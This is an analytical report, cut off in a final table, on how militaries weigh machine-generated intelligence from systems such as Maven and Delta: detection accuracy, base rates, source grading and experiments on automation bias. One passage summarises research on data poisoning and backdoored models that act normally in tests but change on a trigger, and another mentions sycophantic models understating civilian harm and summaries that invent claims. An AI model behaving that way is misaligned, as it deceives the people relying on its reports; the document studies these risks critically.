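# Human judgement and accountability when militaries rely on machine-generated intelligence

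## Machine observations, human reports and the people who act on them

Military intelligence is information about an enemy, the terrain and the people living there that commanders use to decide what to do. For most of history it came from people such as scouts, prisoners and spies, and later photo interpreters and radio operators. Since the late 2010s armed forces have added software that identifies objects in drone video and satellite images, merges reports from many sources and, most recently, drafts assessments in prose. A person normally still decides whether to attack, but often bases that decision on statements generated by software.

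In an invented example, a scout radios that a rocket launcher half covered with netting is under the trees at the north end of a wood, with two or three men beside it. His message is a human report, a statement about the world from a human observer, source or analyst whom others can question about it. An hour later a drone passes over the same wood, and a program draws a box on one frame of its video with the label "launcher", a map position and the figure 80%. This is a machine-generated observation, a statement about the world that software produces from sensor or other data.

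A scout in bad light may mistake a timber lorry for a launcher, and so may a program that labels drone images. An officer can call the scout back and ask how far away he was, how long he watched, and whether he saw launch tubes or only a tarpaulin. The scout may also mention, unprompted, a family car behind the trees. The program cannot explain its label, but staff can study the frame, send the drone round again, or ask the engineers who trained the model how often it mistakes lorries under foliage for launchers.

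The 80% is a confidence score, a number the model attaches to its output as a measure of certainty. How useful it is depends on calibration, which is how closely confidence matches the rate of correct answers. If a well-calibrated model labels a hundred objects with 80% confidence, about eighty of the labels are correct. People can be poorly calibrated too, such as a scout who is always certain but sometimes wrong. Staff also need each report's provenance, the record of where the information came from and what people or programs did to it along the way. Without it, headquarters can't tell whether the launcher on the map comes from the scout's report, the drone's, or two copies of the same message.

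### Who handles the report

Neither report normally goes straight to a gun crew. In a large headquarters several people handle it first, though in a small unit one person may do most of their jobs.

The collector, such as the scout's patrol leader or the drone crew, runs the source and decides where to look and what to send on. An analyst on the intelligence staff then compares the report with radio intercepts, older pictures and the source's past record to decide what it probably means and how far to believe it. Operations staff plan a response by working out which weapon could reach the wood, whether friendly troops are close, and whether the launcher is worth a missile that another target may need. A legal adviser, who usually has no veto, tells the commander whether the proposed attack would be lawful and on what conditions, and the commander decides whether to go ahead.

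That decision is human approval, the formal step at which a person accepts or rejects a recommendation. People often call this having a "human in the loop". Approval alone does not show that anyone exercised judgement, because the log entry can be the same whether a commander studies the frame for ten minutes or clicks past it in seconds. It does help to establish who is responsible, meaning the person to whom others can attribute the decision. That person is accountable only if someone makes them explain the decision and bear the consequences, so a commander can be responsible for a strike on a timber lorry without being held accountable for it.

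Software can shorten this chain. In Hendrix (2026), *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, the journalist Katrina Manson describes how Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who led the main American programme day to day, fought to send AI output directly to operations, bypassing the intelligence staff. He did so because he had watched useful information fail to reach troops in Iraq and Afghanistan, where records of roadside bombs were poor. But an operations officer who sees the box on the video without an analyst's view of it has to judge whether it is correct as well as how to use it, and is trained only for the second task.

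Human reports now travel through the same software as machine observations. According to *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026), the Corps has replaced its manual process for filing situation reports with an application inside its AI-enabled battle management system. A commander may therefore see a scout's report and a drone's label as two marks on the same screen.

People can trust a machine's output too much or too little. Automation bias is relying on the output more than its accuracy warrants, as an officer may do when he strikes a wood on the basis of an unchecked label. Algorithm aversion is rejecting the output although it is at least as reliable as the alternative, as an officer does when he ignores a good detector because he prefers a tired scout. Which officer is at fault depends on how accurate the detector is in that terrain, and the officer may not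 know this.

### Detecting, merging, drafting

Decision-support systems (DSS) are programs that gather, rank or interpret information, and may recommend an action for a person to accept or reject. They are older than the present wave of AI. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) gives the example of a program that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed, using a fixed formula that always gives the same answer for the same input. Newer systems find statistical patterns in large datasets, and their users often cannot trace how an input led to an output. Nadibaidze and colleagues distrust the word "support" because it implies that the software strengthens the human role, when in some cases the software appears to weaken it.

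Three uses of such software need separating, because a person checks each in a different way.

Object detection is the narrowest kind of machine observation. The program marks a vehicle, a building or a person in an image, and a trained person can compare the mark with the picture. *Hé lộ vũ khí uy lực nhất của Ukraine*, an article in the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Hà Tĩnh, describes this at a Ukrainian command post. Software drew boxes on live drone video, green for Russian equipment, blue for Ukrainian forces and orange where the two were hard to tell apart. When a red box flashed around a running Russian soldier, a duty officer typed in the coordinates. A diamond appeared on the map shared with every unit nearby, and within minutes three attack drones were in the air. The officer had entered the mark because software had drawn a box, so whether the other units should treat it as a human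 report depends on how carefully he looked before typing.

A picture merged from many reports can mislead even when no detector has failed. Personnel mainly used the early version of Ukraine's battlefield map to record Russian positions. According to TechRadar's *Better than Palantir*, wrong entries accumulated for lack of verification until commanders struggled to tell which of the equipment on the map was real. Checking a merged picture means going back to the separate reports behind it, which is possible only if the software has kept them.

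Drafting assessments or recommendations is the task furthest removed from the sensor data. The output may be a paragraph stating that a launcher is about to fire, or a proposal to hit it with a particular missile. The reader has to check an inference, and the video can confirm or refute only part of it. A chat assistant can answer follow-up questions, which makes it feel more like a human scout than a detector does, but its answers are more machine output, not the account of someone who was there.

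*Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, divides the functions slightly differently, into describing, predicting and recommending. Its more useful distinction is between decision-support systems and autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention once someone has activated them. An autonomous weapon that misidentifies a target can kill at once, whereas the same error by a decision-support system causes harm only if people act on it. The whole case for keeping a person between the system and the attack depends on that condition, and it is weak if the person accepts whatever the system produces.

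### The systems in use

The American example is the Maven Smart System, developed by Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon effort that began in 2017 with labelling drone footage, and it does all three jobs. *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) lists among its inputs object detection from drone video, satellite imagery, troop records and supply data. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* describes a screen on which yellow outlines mark possible targets and blue ones mark friendly forces and no-strike zones, and a separate tool that proposes a weapon for each target. According to Manson, American forces were also using a large language model, Anthropic's Claude, within Maven during the 2026 war with Iran.

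Maven's standing rose quickly that year. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, put the number of users at over 100,000 in September, up from about 50,000 in January, as Harper (2026) reported in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*. That figure comes from an official promoting the system and counts people with access or some use, so it does not show how many act on its output. Terrill gives a smaller but more informative figure for the Marines, about 5,500 of whom used it in the month before an August training summit. Since 1 October the Marine Corps has extended accounts to every echelon. Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg had ordered in March that Maven become a "program of record", with its own stable funding, by the end of September, according to a Reuters dispatch that Newsmax carried as *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026). In the same dispatch,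 Palantir says that its software makes no lethal decisions and that humans select and approve targets.

Volunteers began developing Ukraine's Delta in 2014 to get drone observations to the artillery faster than a chain of radio calls allowed. It is now a set of tools for tracking the battlefield, handling intelligence, and planning and running missions. According to NATO Allied Command Transformation, its map accepts entries that people type in as well as feeds from radars, trackers and satellites, so human and machine reports share one display by design. A detection program called Avengers works inside Delta's video module. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, in *12 000 enemy targets are detected by the Ukrainian military weekly*, credited Avengers with detecting 12,000 vehicles and other pieces of equipment a week in 2024, a figure that includes any incorrect detections. Developers have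 since built a chat assistant, SPECTR, to help commanders plan attacks, according to РБК-Україна's *Секрет українських перемог*, a summary of reporting by The New York Times.

An August 2025 order put Delta into use at all levels of Ukraine's forces, and TechRadar reports that it has more than 200,000 users. On 24 November 2026 Ukraine announced that Germany had signed a letter of intent to become the first foreign country with access to Delta. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine states in *Germany will become the first country to receive access to Ukraine’s DELTA* (2026) that a further agreement must still settle the practical and legal terms, and that Germany will not see Ukraine's combat data.

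Gospel and Lavender are Israeli, and much less is public about them. Gospel proposes buildings and other structures as targets. According to journalists who interviewed Israeli intelligence officers, Lavender rates people in Gaza by how likely they are to belong to an armed group. The Israeli military has called it a database for cross-checking intelligence sources and denied that it is a list of people to attack. Both systems became known through the war that began in October 2023, and most public information about them dates from 2023 and 2024. Israel has released nothing comparable to the American user counts, so the systems' status in late 2026 is uncertain.

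### What the law asks, and how much time there is

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, places three duties on anyone who plans or decides on an attack. Distinction requires directing attacks only at fighters and military objects. Proportionality forbids an attack when the civilian harm that the attacker expects would be excessive compared with the concrete military gain. Precaution requires doing what is practically possible to verify the target and spare civilians, including calling off the attack if the facts turn out to be different. The first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, sets out these duties in detail. The United States and Israel have not joined it but accept the basic duties as binding custom.

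In the wood, the label "launcher" bears mainly on distinction. The family car matters for proportionality, but a detector trained on military vehicles may not mark it. Precautions include considering whether to send the drone round again, and somebody has to think of that. Blanchard and Bruun worry that people will also rely on the software for legal judgements, until they become passive approvers.

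How much checking is practical depends on how the target came up. Staff choose a deliberate target in advance. They research it, put it on a list, pick a weapon and take legal advice, perhaps over weeks. An emerging target appears during operations, and military doctrine calls attacks on such targets "dynamic". The wood is a deliberate target if analysts have suspected it as a launch site since spring, but if the launcher drove in at ten past six and may leave by half past, it is an emerging target, and the analyst, the lawyer and the commander must share the minutes that remain. According to РБК-Україна's summary, Ukrainian commanders credit Delta with cutting the time from detection to strike from about 20 minutes to between three and five.

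More planning time does not guarantee accuracy. When a target emerges suddenly, the observation is fresh but people have little chance to test it. They have more time to test an observation of a deliberate target, but it may be out of date. Blanchard and Bruun divide targeting into setting objectives, finding targets and choosing the means, carrying out the attack, and assessing the result. Force is used during the attack, but the decision to use it can originate earlier. A machine-generated observation that helped put a building on a target list in March may go unexamined when the commander approves the strike in June.

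### When the wood is across a border

Mistakes of this kind can also matter between states that are not yet at war. Strategic stability means that rival states have little incentive to strike first in a crisis or to enter an arms race. Among nuclear powers, it depends largely on each side having a second-strike force, meaning nuclear weapons that can survive an enemy's first attack and be used to retaliate.

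If the launcher belongs to a nuclear-armed neighbour and the image is wrongly labelled "preparing to fire", a government that acts on the label may cause inadvertent escalation, in which a conflict grows through error or misreading in a way that neither side intended. The officer who accepted the label faced the same choice as one who only wanted to hit a launcher, but a mistake could do far more harm.

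Cases ranging from the drone image to that crisis raise three questions. How much weight do people give machine reports, and how much should they give them? Who is accountable when someone acts on a report that was wrong? Does relying on these reports make war between states more likely?

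## How a sensor detection becomes an intelligence report

How much weight a machine report deserves depends partly on how it was processed before anyone read it. A drone's sensor collects an image, and a program detects an object in it and scores the detection. If the score passes a threshold, other software merges the detection with more reports and stores the result, which a language model may then write up. Each step gives the commander something useful but also removes detail that the commander often can't recover.

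### Collecting and detecting

Collection supplies the image and limits what later analysis can establish. An image taken at 6:10 cannot show what was there at 6:30, and it may leave out the family car behind the trees. Someone also chose to fly over this wood rather than the farmland beside it. That choice matters because the same detector produces a much more accurate list of targets where military vehicles are common than where they are rare.

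Armed forces use software to analyse images largely because people cannot look at them all. Before Maven, American staff sometimes analysed as little as 4% of their drone footage, Manson recalls in The Verge's *How Project Maven taught the military to love AI* (2026). *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a 2022 estimate by the technology chief of Maxar, a company that sells satellite images, that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day's worth. He had a commercial reason to stress the number, but most images would go unseen even if the true figure were a tenth of that.

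Detection reduces the picture to a type of object and a position. The program learns from images that people have labelled by hand, and training one Maven algorithm might take 10,000 of them, according to *Point, click, destroy* (2026), The Economist's review of Manson's book. It learns what launchers look like in those images, along with the usual background, light and camera angle. Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024), in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, warn that models tend to fail in settings that differ from the ones they learned in. For example, a model trained to find flooded buildings in overhead images of Houston would not necessarily work in Germany or Russia, where the landscape looks different. Users do not always notice when a model's performance declines.

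Maven had this problem repeatedly. In 2017 its algorithms labelled clouds over Somalia as flying school buses, and a year later they mistook trees in Afghanistan for people. *Point, click, destroy* reports that models with a 70% success rate in Afghanistan had a 30% success rate in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty ground. In Ukraine, the algorithms struggled with snow and with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets. American staff sent new satellite images of Russian equipment home to retrain the algorithms, which became much better at spotting tanks, according to The Verge. Engineers can fix this kind of failure if someone notices it and there is time to gather new images, but there may not be time in the first days of a war.

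Camouflage is harder to fix because the enemy keeps changing it. Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures fewer than half of targets for this reason. He published no test to support the figure, but he sells such systems and so has little motive to understate their performance. He expected better results in large offensives, when equipment is out in the open.

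### How accurate the software is, and how accurate people are

A detector can miss a real launcher or mistake a timber lorry for one. Published "accuracy" figures rarely separate these two errors, so the figures are harder to use than they seem.

The earliest public accuracy figures for Maven date from December 2017. UAS Vision, reprinting a report by the news site Defense One, described a trial on video from a small ScanEagle drone in the Middle East. After a few days the software correctly identified people, cars and types of building about 60% of the time. After just over a week and several updates, the figure was about 80%. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), another review of Manson's book, reports worse results from the early deployment in Somalia, where more than half of the detections were wrong and special operators at first disconnected the software.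 Both accounts could be true, because a program can recognise most of the vehicles in a video and still mistake many other objects, such as rocks, for targets.

The 60% now quoted for Maven is a different number, from a 2024 Bloomberg report. Military Times attributes it to Pentagon data and compares it with 84% for human analysts, adding that Maven's rate fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a news summary of the Bloomberg report, adds that the analysts worked with the 18th Airborne Corps, the Army formation that pioneered the use of Maven for targeting, and that the training data leaned towards deserts. Much of the debate rests on the 60% figure, but neither account gives the number of images, the mix of misses and false alarms, or the time each analyst had, so the support for it is thin.

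No newer official percentage appears to be public. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial images for the American government, took over Maven's imagery work in 2023. Its web page *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* lists "improving the accuracy of our models to meet or exceed human" performance among the objectives the agency has helped commands with. The page gives no figures or test conditions, and does not make clear whether the models have reached that level. The agency has launched a pilot scheme to accredit models, which may eventually produce firmer evidence of accuracy. Officials have been more willing to give figures for speed and volume. By the time the agency's director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, retired in November 2025, its models were detecting objects nearly five times faster than before and had made billions of detections, according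 to Hvylya's *From 100 to 5,000 Targets a Day*.

Manson gives the closest figure to a later measurement. *Point, click, destroy* reports that Maven still produced ten incorrect detections per square kilometre assessed long after its deployment in Ukraine. At that rate, an area of 50 by 20 kilometres would produce 10,000 incorrect detections.

People also make mistakes with the same material. In the 2024 comparison, the analysts got about one object in six wrong. Maxar (2020) found that people looking at the sharpest commercial satellite images disagreed about whether a given parking space held a car. They took 25 minutes on average to count the cars in a square kilometre, while the company's algorithm counted 1,267 in under half a second. The algorithm's count is harder to verify than its speed because people disagreed about what the images showed.

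Analysts' attention also lapses. Just before one American drone strike, an analyst took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into view. When staff later ran Maven on the same video, it detected the shepherd in less than a second. In a raid that Kraus describes, an algorithm picked out a person hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen. These stories come from people close to the programme, and nobody seems to have counted how often analysts caught what the software missed. But some human errors have been deadly. In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul, carried out without Maven, killed ten civilians. A member of the Maven team later claimed that AI on the video feed would have saved them, but nobody can test that claim.

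On the 2024 figures, an analyst studying a picture does better than Maven. The comparison changes when the analyst opens only forty of a thousand pictures, because they will miss any launcher in the rest. Human sources also have weaknesses that image tests don't measure. Scouts misjudge distance and get frightened, and paid informers may lie. But their errors vary from person to person, whereas every copy of a detector that cannot recognise tanks in snow has the same flaw.

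### Scores, thresholds and rare objects

When a detector labels an object a launcher with 80% confidence, the score reflects how closely the image resembles the launchers in its training data. It doesn't take into account whether the enemy's rocket regiment left the district last week. Engineers can improve calibration by testing the model on labelled images and rescaling its scores, but the correction holds only in conditions similar to the test. In 2021 an experimental US Air Force targeting tool was right about 25% of the time in real conditions, though its confidence score was 90%. Major General Daniel Simpson, quoted by Military Times, said the tool "was confidently wrong" and blamed the training data.

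Some scores also estimate things a camera cannot show, such as intent. In War on the Rocks' *59 Percent Likely Hostile*, the pilot Daniel Eichler and the data engineer Ronald Thompson imagine a soldier whose tablet reports that a drone has spotted three men a kilometre away, with a 59% chance of being hostile given their location, activity and appearance. To calibrate that figure, engineers would need a record of many similar groups and what each one turned out to intend, and such records are rare in war.

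Someone has to set the threshold, the score above which a detection goes forward. A lower threshold lets through more false alarms, and a higher one excludes more real targets. Setting it is a military judgement about which error is worse, even if an engineer made it months earlier. Detections below the threshold usually disappear from view. If the threshold is 50%, these could include a launcher under good netting that scored 45%, while detections that scored 51% and 97% can become identical symbols on a map.

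A flag is also less likely to be correct when the target is rare. Suppose one object in 100 around the wood is military, and the detector flags 90% of the military objects and 5% of the rest. Out of 10,000 objects, 100 are military, and the detector flags 90 of them. It also flags 495 of the other 9,900, which are things like lorries, barns and log piles. Staff therefore receive 585 flags, of which only 90, or about 15%, are correct.

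The calculation is an application of Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence:

P(military, given a flag) = (0.90 × 0.01) / (0.90 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) ≈ 0.15

The officer needs to know what share of the flags mark military objects. Many people expect the answer to be near 90%, but that figure is the share of military objects that receive a flag.

The calculation is quicker with odds. Before a flag, the odds that an object is military are 1 to 99. The detector flags 90% of military objects and 5% of others, so a flag multiplies the odds by 18, to 18 to 99. On a stretch of front where half the objects are military, the odds start at 1 to 1, and a flag from the same detector, with the same accuracy, raises them to 18 to 1, a probability of about 95%.

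A stricter threshold makes a larger share of the flags correct, but it also makes the detector miss more military objects. Suppose it cuts the false alarm rate to 1% but finds only 60% of the military objects. Staff then receive 60 correct flags and 99 wrong ones, so about 38% of the flags are correct, but the detector misses 40 military objects instead of 10.

### When a second source counts

Merging is supposed to solve this problem by bringing in other evidence. Suppose a radar on another aircraft checks the 585 flagged objects, and that it is as accurate as the camera but makes its errors independently. It would flag 81 of the 90 military objects and about 25 of the 495 others. An object flagged by both sensors would be military about 77% of the time. If a third independent source of the same quality also flagged it, the probability would rise above 98%.

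Two sources are independent here if, for any given object, an error by one does not make an error by the other more likely. A report drawn from the same image is not at all independent, because it repeats the 495 mistakes along with the 90 correct flags, so the probability stays at 15%.

Many real cases lie in between. Suppose another program analyses a different frame of the video, and shadows and netting cause it to repeat the original detector's errors half the time. It confirms 81 military objects and about 248 others, so the probability that a confirmed object is military rises only to 25%. If the independent radar checks a flagged object and finds nothing military, the probability drops to about 2%. A database that keeps confirmations but discards failed searches will therefore mislead its users even if every report in it is accurate.

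Staff can easily count one detection twice without noticing. An analyst copies the drone's label into a written report, a neighbouring headquarters enters the report in its own database, and an hour later the launcher comes back as "reporting from another unit". The mark that the Ukrainian duty officer typed in from a software box carried the same risk. People double-counted long before computers, for instance when two patrols talked to the same villager, but software makes it faster and harder to spot. Maven now takes in more than 179 data feeds, according to GZERO Media (2026), but the number of feeds doesn't show how many independent sources support a given mark. To find that out, staff need a record that traces the mark back to the original image or witness.

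### How armies grade human reports

Intelligence staffs have long had a way to record such doubts. Under NATO and American doctrine, they give a report from a human source a letter for the source's reliability and a number for the information's credibility.

| Letter | Source | Digit | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
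| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | No basis for judging | 6 | No basis for judging |

The letter depends on the source's past record and access, and the digit on how well the report fits with other information. A scout with a good record whose sighting matches earlier signs of a launch site might earn B2. If a radio intercept confirmed an unknown villager's story, the report would get F1. An F or a 6 means that staff lack the information to make a judgement, so neither is the lowest grade. Doctrine keeps the two grades separate because a source's reliability does not determine whether a particular report is true. A 1 requires confirmation from independent sources, so anyone who awards it has to check where the other reports came from.

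The system is rough. Doctrine attaches no percentages to the words, so one officer's "probably true" may be another's "possibly true", and a report can get too favourable a digit just because its source is trusted. But the grade still records two things that a confidence score, which comes from one image, leaves out. Staff could grade detectors in the same way. The letter would reflect the detector's record in this terrain and season with this camera, and the digit would reflect how the detection compares with other reports. A detector trained on desert images and never tested over snowy woodland would be an F there, even with a score of 80%.

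### Decoys, planted data and invented images

The errors described so far are accidental, but an enemy who knows how the detector works can cause them deliberately. If the detector flags a wooden launcher as often as a real one, a flag doesn't help tell them apart, because it multiplies the odds by 1 instead of 18. Another camera will probably be fooled too, but engine heat, radio traffic or a person who inspects the launcher up close may reveal whether it is real. Decoys also fool people, and armies built them for that purpose long before detection software existed. There seems to be no public test of whether decoys fool analysts or detectors more often.

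In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways distinguish attacks on a model's training from attacks on its inputs. In data poisoning, an adversary corrupts the training data so that the model learns subtly wrong behaviour, which is difficult to detect afterwards. An adversary can also feed false sensor data to a sound model during operations. The paper also describes tampered models that behave normally in tests but change their behaviour when a particular trigger appears. Experimenters have observed these failures in advanced AI models. Rosen and Anderson-Samways consider them plausible in military systems but don't say how often any of them occurs.

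Fabricated material can enter at the collection stage too. Krohley (2025), in *Anchoring Intelligence*, argues that AI can now produce satellite images of deployments that never happened, and that one system can run thousands of false social media accounts. Military planners rely on such open sources to understand civilian populations. If one program wrote a thousand posts about tanks on a road, those posts amount to a single hostile source, even though they look like overwhelming confirmation. Krohley wants soldiers on the ground to supply structured reports as a check. He offers no data, and he runs an advisory firm that specialises in intelligence analysis. His proposal still makes sense, because a soldier who has seen the empty road, rather than read about it online, has evidence independent of the posts.

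### From database to commander

A stored detection is easy to search and combine with others, but the entry often holds less than the original. The image may be on another system, and the score may be missing. A greater danger is that the entry is out of date. In 1999 American forces bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after working from a map that had its location wrong. Manson recalls in The Verge that one map did show the new location, and that someone who was worried telephoned but could not reach anybody in time. No AI was involved in that bombing. According to preliminary findings, an outdated entry also led to the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran. Connected databases might have exposed the conflict between the Belgrade maps, or they might have delivered the wrong location sooner. An entry should therefore record when someone last checked the place itself. The date of the last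 edit can be misleading, because reformatting a file may update it.

Models also get worse as the world changes and their training data no longer matches it. *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter et al., 2024), a study that British intelligence bodies commissioned from the Alan Turing Institute, cites research in which this happened to 91% of machine-learning models. It also warns that errors can accumulate when one model's output becomes another's input, and that a biased model can steer collection towards data that resembles its own mistakes, which then raises its confidence scores.

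In the *Whitworth transcript* (2024), the NGA director describes computer vision that makes detections and then sometimes "renders automatic findings and text". A fixed template can only fill in blanks, but a language model can turn "launcher, 80%, one frame, 18:10" into "A rocket launcher has taken up position at the north end of the wood and is preparing to fire." This sentence is easier to read than the record, but it leaves out the 80% and the single frame, and the preparations to fire are made up. A reader can't tell this from the sentence alone.

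Hughes and colleagues want language models to cite their sources accurately so that analysts can verify the text, but this works only if somebody opens the sources. Rosen and Anderson-Samways add the risk of sycophancy, where a model gives its users the answer they would like, such as a low estimate of civilian harm. No armed force appears to have published how often its summaries contain false statements. Human drafters lose caveats too, though an inquiry can at least ask them why. Hughes and colleagues cite the Butler Review of 2004, an official British inquiry, which found that several key judgements about Iraq's weapons did not properly reflect the limits of the underlying intelligence.

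By the time a result reaches a commander, it may not be obvious that a machine produced it. Hvylya reports that Joe O'Callaghan of the NGA told Manson that some commanders deny using AI, but "when you ask them what they're looking at on screen, it's the AI". His agency has started to label its output. Products that no person has handled carry a border with the words "machine-generated GEOINT", short for geospatial intelligence, according to Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’*. A matrix shows whether a machine interpreted the image, distributed the product or did both. Software also fills in the label, and the agency would not release the label's full text. Whitworth wanted commanders and the president to have this information so that they could ask further questions. Judging by his description, they can learn from the label that no analyst has checked the product. They may not be able to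 learn how often the model is right in such conditions, or whether independent evidence supports the product.

In the British study, Hughes and colleagues advise against labelling every use of AI. They argue that a notice would burden the reader for no benefit if AI only helped to find a document, and that the case for one is stronger the more the conclusion depends on the AI output. They interviewed officials and analysts and ran an exercise with 16 senior officials. Some of the senior officials wanted much more technical detail than others, so the researchers propose a plain assessment with a technical annex on request. Analysts would summarise a model's error rates and other measures as its accuracy and its past consistency, then combine those into one "statistical confidence" rating. That rating would help them choose a phrase from the Probability Yardstick, the British scale on which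 "likely", for instance, means 55 to 75%.

A single rating is convenient, but it combines what the letter and digit rate separately, and a reader who sees only "likely" cannot tell that two supporting reports came from one image. Hughes and colleagues recommended that the official who sets British analytical standards write formal guidance, including on when to disclose the use of AI. Their study excluded operational and tactical decisions, so the advice suits a minister who has time to ask for the annex. An officer with twenty minutes before the launcher leaves needs to see the age of the image and the number of independent sources on the map symbol itself.

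## Whether soldiers believe a machine or a human analyst

A map symbol that shows the age of an image and the number of independent sources helps only if officers give it the right weight. Much of the legal and ethical writing on decision-support systems predicts that officers will trust the machine too much, until their approval becomes a formality. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, objects that writers repeat this prediction so often, usually without evidence, that it risks becoming conventional wisdom. Shereshevsky, a law lecturer at the University of Haifa, helped run one of the experiments that now provide some evidence. So far the experiments give the prediction little support, though they also test less than their headline results suggest.

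Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, set out the usual explanations for automation bias. People save mental effort where they can, and accepting a computer's answer is easier than working one out. Computer output also looks objective and precise. A person who follows it may feel less guilt if the result is terrible, because some of the blame seems to belong to the system or to whoever ordered its use. Psychologists call this moral buffering.

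Algorithm aversion could also sway an officer deciding whether to strike the wood. People have relied on their own eyes all their lives, and may prefer a familiar method even when they accept that a new one works just as well. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) cites research in which people became warier of algorithms as the stakes rose, and warier still after watching one fail, even if it was normally reliable.

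### A machine's word against an intelligence officer's

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky, appeared in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July. The researchers built a close replica of an AI system used in military targeting and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants decided whether to approve simulated strikes, with intelligence from either the system or human analysts. The researchers' University of Haifa project description, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, had left open which source soldiers would favour. Soldiers might see AI as more objective, but they might also worry about its limits and about who would answer for its mistakes.

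According to Shereshevsky, the soldiers approved strikes more readily on information from intelligence officers than on information from the system, especially when the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. He reports that more detailed information eliminated the gap. In the paper's abstract, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), the researchers claim only that "explainable AI" features, which show users some of the basis for an output, reduced the aversion to the system.

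Shereshevsky also says that the team found no evidence of automation bias. That claim is harder to establish, because whether officers rely too much on a machine depends on how accurate it is, which approval rates don't measure. Suppose, with invented figures, that officers approve 70% of the strikes an analyst proposes and 60% of those a machine proposes, which shows a clear preference for the analyst. If only half of the machine's proposals are sound, the officers approve at least ten bad strikes in every hundred it proposes, so they trust it too much even though they appear averse to it. If 95% of its proposals are sound, they reject at least 35 good ones in every hundred.

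Soldiers who prefer a human analyst may also be right, in which case their preference is not algorithm aversion. In the 2024 figures for Maven, analysts were considerably more reliable than the software, so a soldier who had read those figures would have good reason to trust the analyst more.

A better measure of judgement compares what people do with good and bad advice:

discrimination = P(approve, given sound advice) − P(approve, given unsound advice)

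An officer who approves everything, approves nothing or tosses a coin scores 0, and one who never makes a mistake scores 1. If extra detail on the screen raises approval of sound and unsound proposals equally, it has made the machine more persuasive without improving anyone's judgement. The abstract mentions "more thoughtful evaluations" of the recommendations, which would be a gain if this means people became better at rejecting the bad ones.

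A simulated strike also differs from a shift at a headquarters. Reports of very short reviews in Gaza concern officers with many targets to get through, and people who scrutinise a handful of scenarios for a researcher may not examine the eightieth target of a night as closely. Shereshevsky calls the work a single study with clear limitations, but it does undermine the idea that soldiers defer to a machine simply because it is a machine.

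Senior American officers also say that their trust has conditions. In October 2023, Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College surveyed officers at the Army and Naval war colleges, most of them aged 36 to 55. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) describes the conjoint survey, in which each officer rated nine invented versions of an AI-enabled Army technology in a war against a peer adversary. The versions varied at random in purpose, precision, human control, civilian casualties and regulation, among other features, so that Lushenko could estimate how much each feature mattered.

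On a scale from 0 to 1, the officers' average trust in AI rose from 0.59 for moderate precision to 0.70 for maximum precision. They also trusted AI more when it operated under international regulation and when people kept some control over it. Trust averaged 0.68 for intelligence collection, about 0.07 higher than for strikes.

The distinction between intelligence and strikes is hard to apply to decision-support systems, whose output starts as intelligence and may end in a strike. An officer who would hesitate over "AI for strikes" might accept a system's identification of a launcher as "AI for intelligence", even though it could lead to the same strike. Lushenko asked officers about imaginary systems, so his findings do not establish whether they behave this way in practice. He also told them how precise each system was, which an officer using a real system may not know.

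### Advice that the researchers knew was wrong

Testing whether people accept a machine's errors requires giving them advice that the researchers know is wrong. For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave such advice to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians aged 25 or under who had been to university. These civilians came from a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, which Horowitz and Kahn had run with the same task in 2022.

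Participants had to say whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy, based on the taper of its wings, the shape of the wing tips and the tail. They practised five times with feedback, then did ten rounds with some features hidden and 7 or 10 seconds for each picture. After they answered, a supposed team member gave its own identification, and they could keep or change theirs. The researchers described this adviser as an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random, so an "extensively tested" adviser was wrong as often as any other. In one of the nine conditions, participants got no advice.

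The main comparison uses the five easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture. Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and civilians in 9.0%. By the researchers' count, both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. Kahn and colleagues conclude that cadets are less prone to automation bias, and that aversion is the more common error in both groups.

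These percentages seem to be shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, whether the advice was right or wrong. Four of the nine conditions involved AI advice, so 236 cadets with five easier rounds each should have produced about 524 such rounds, close to the paper's total of 516 for cadets. The advice was wrong in only half of these rounds, so cadets who received wrong advice followed it at about twice the published rate.

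| Easier rounds with AI advice | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
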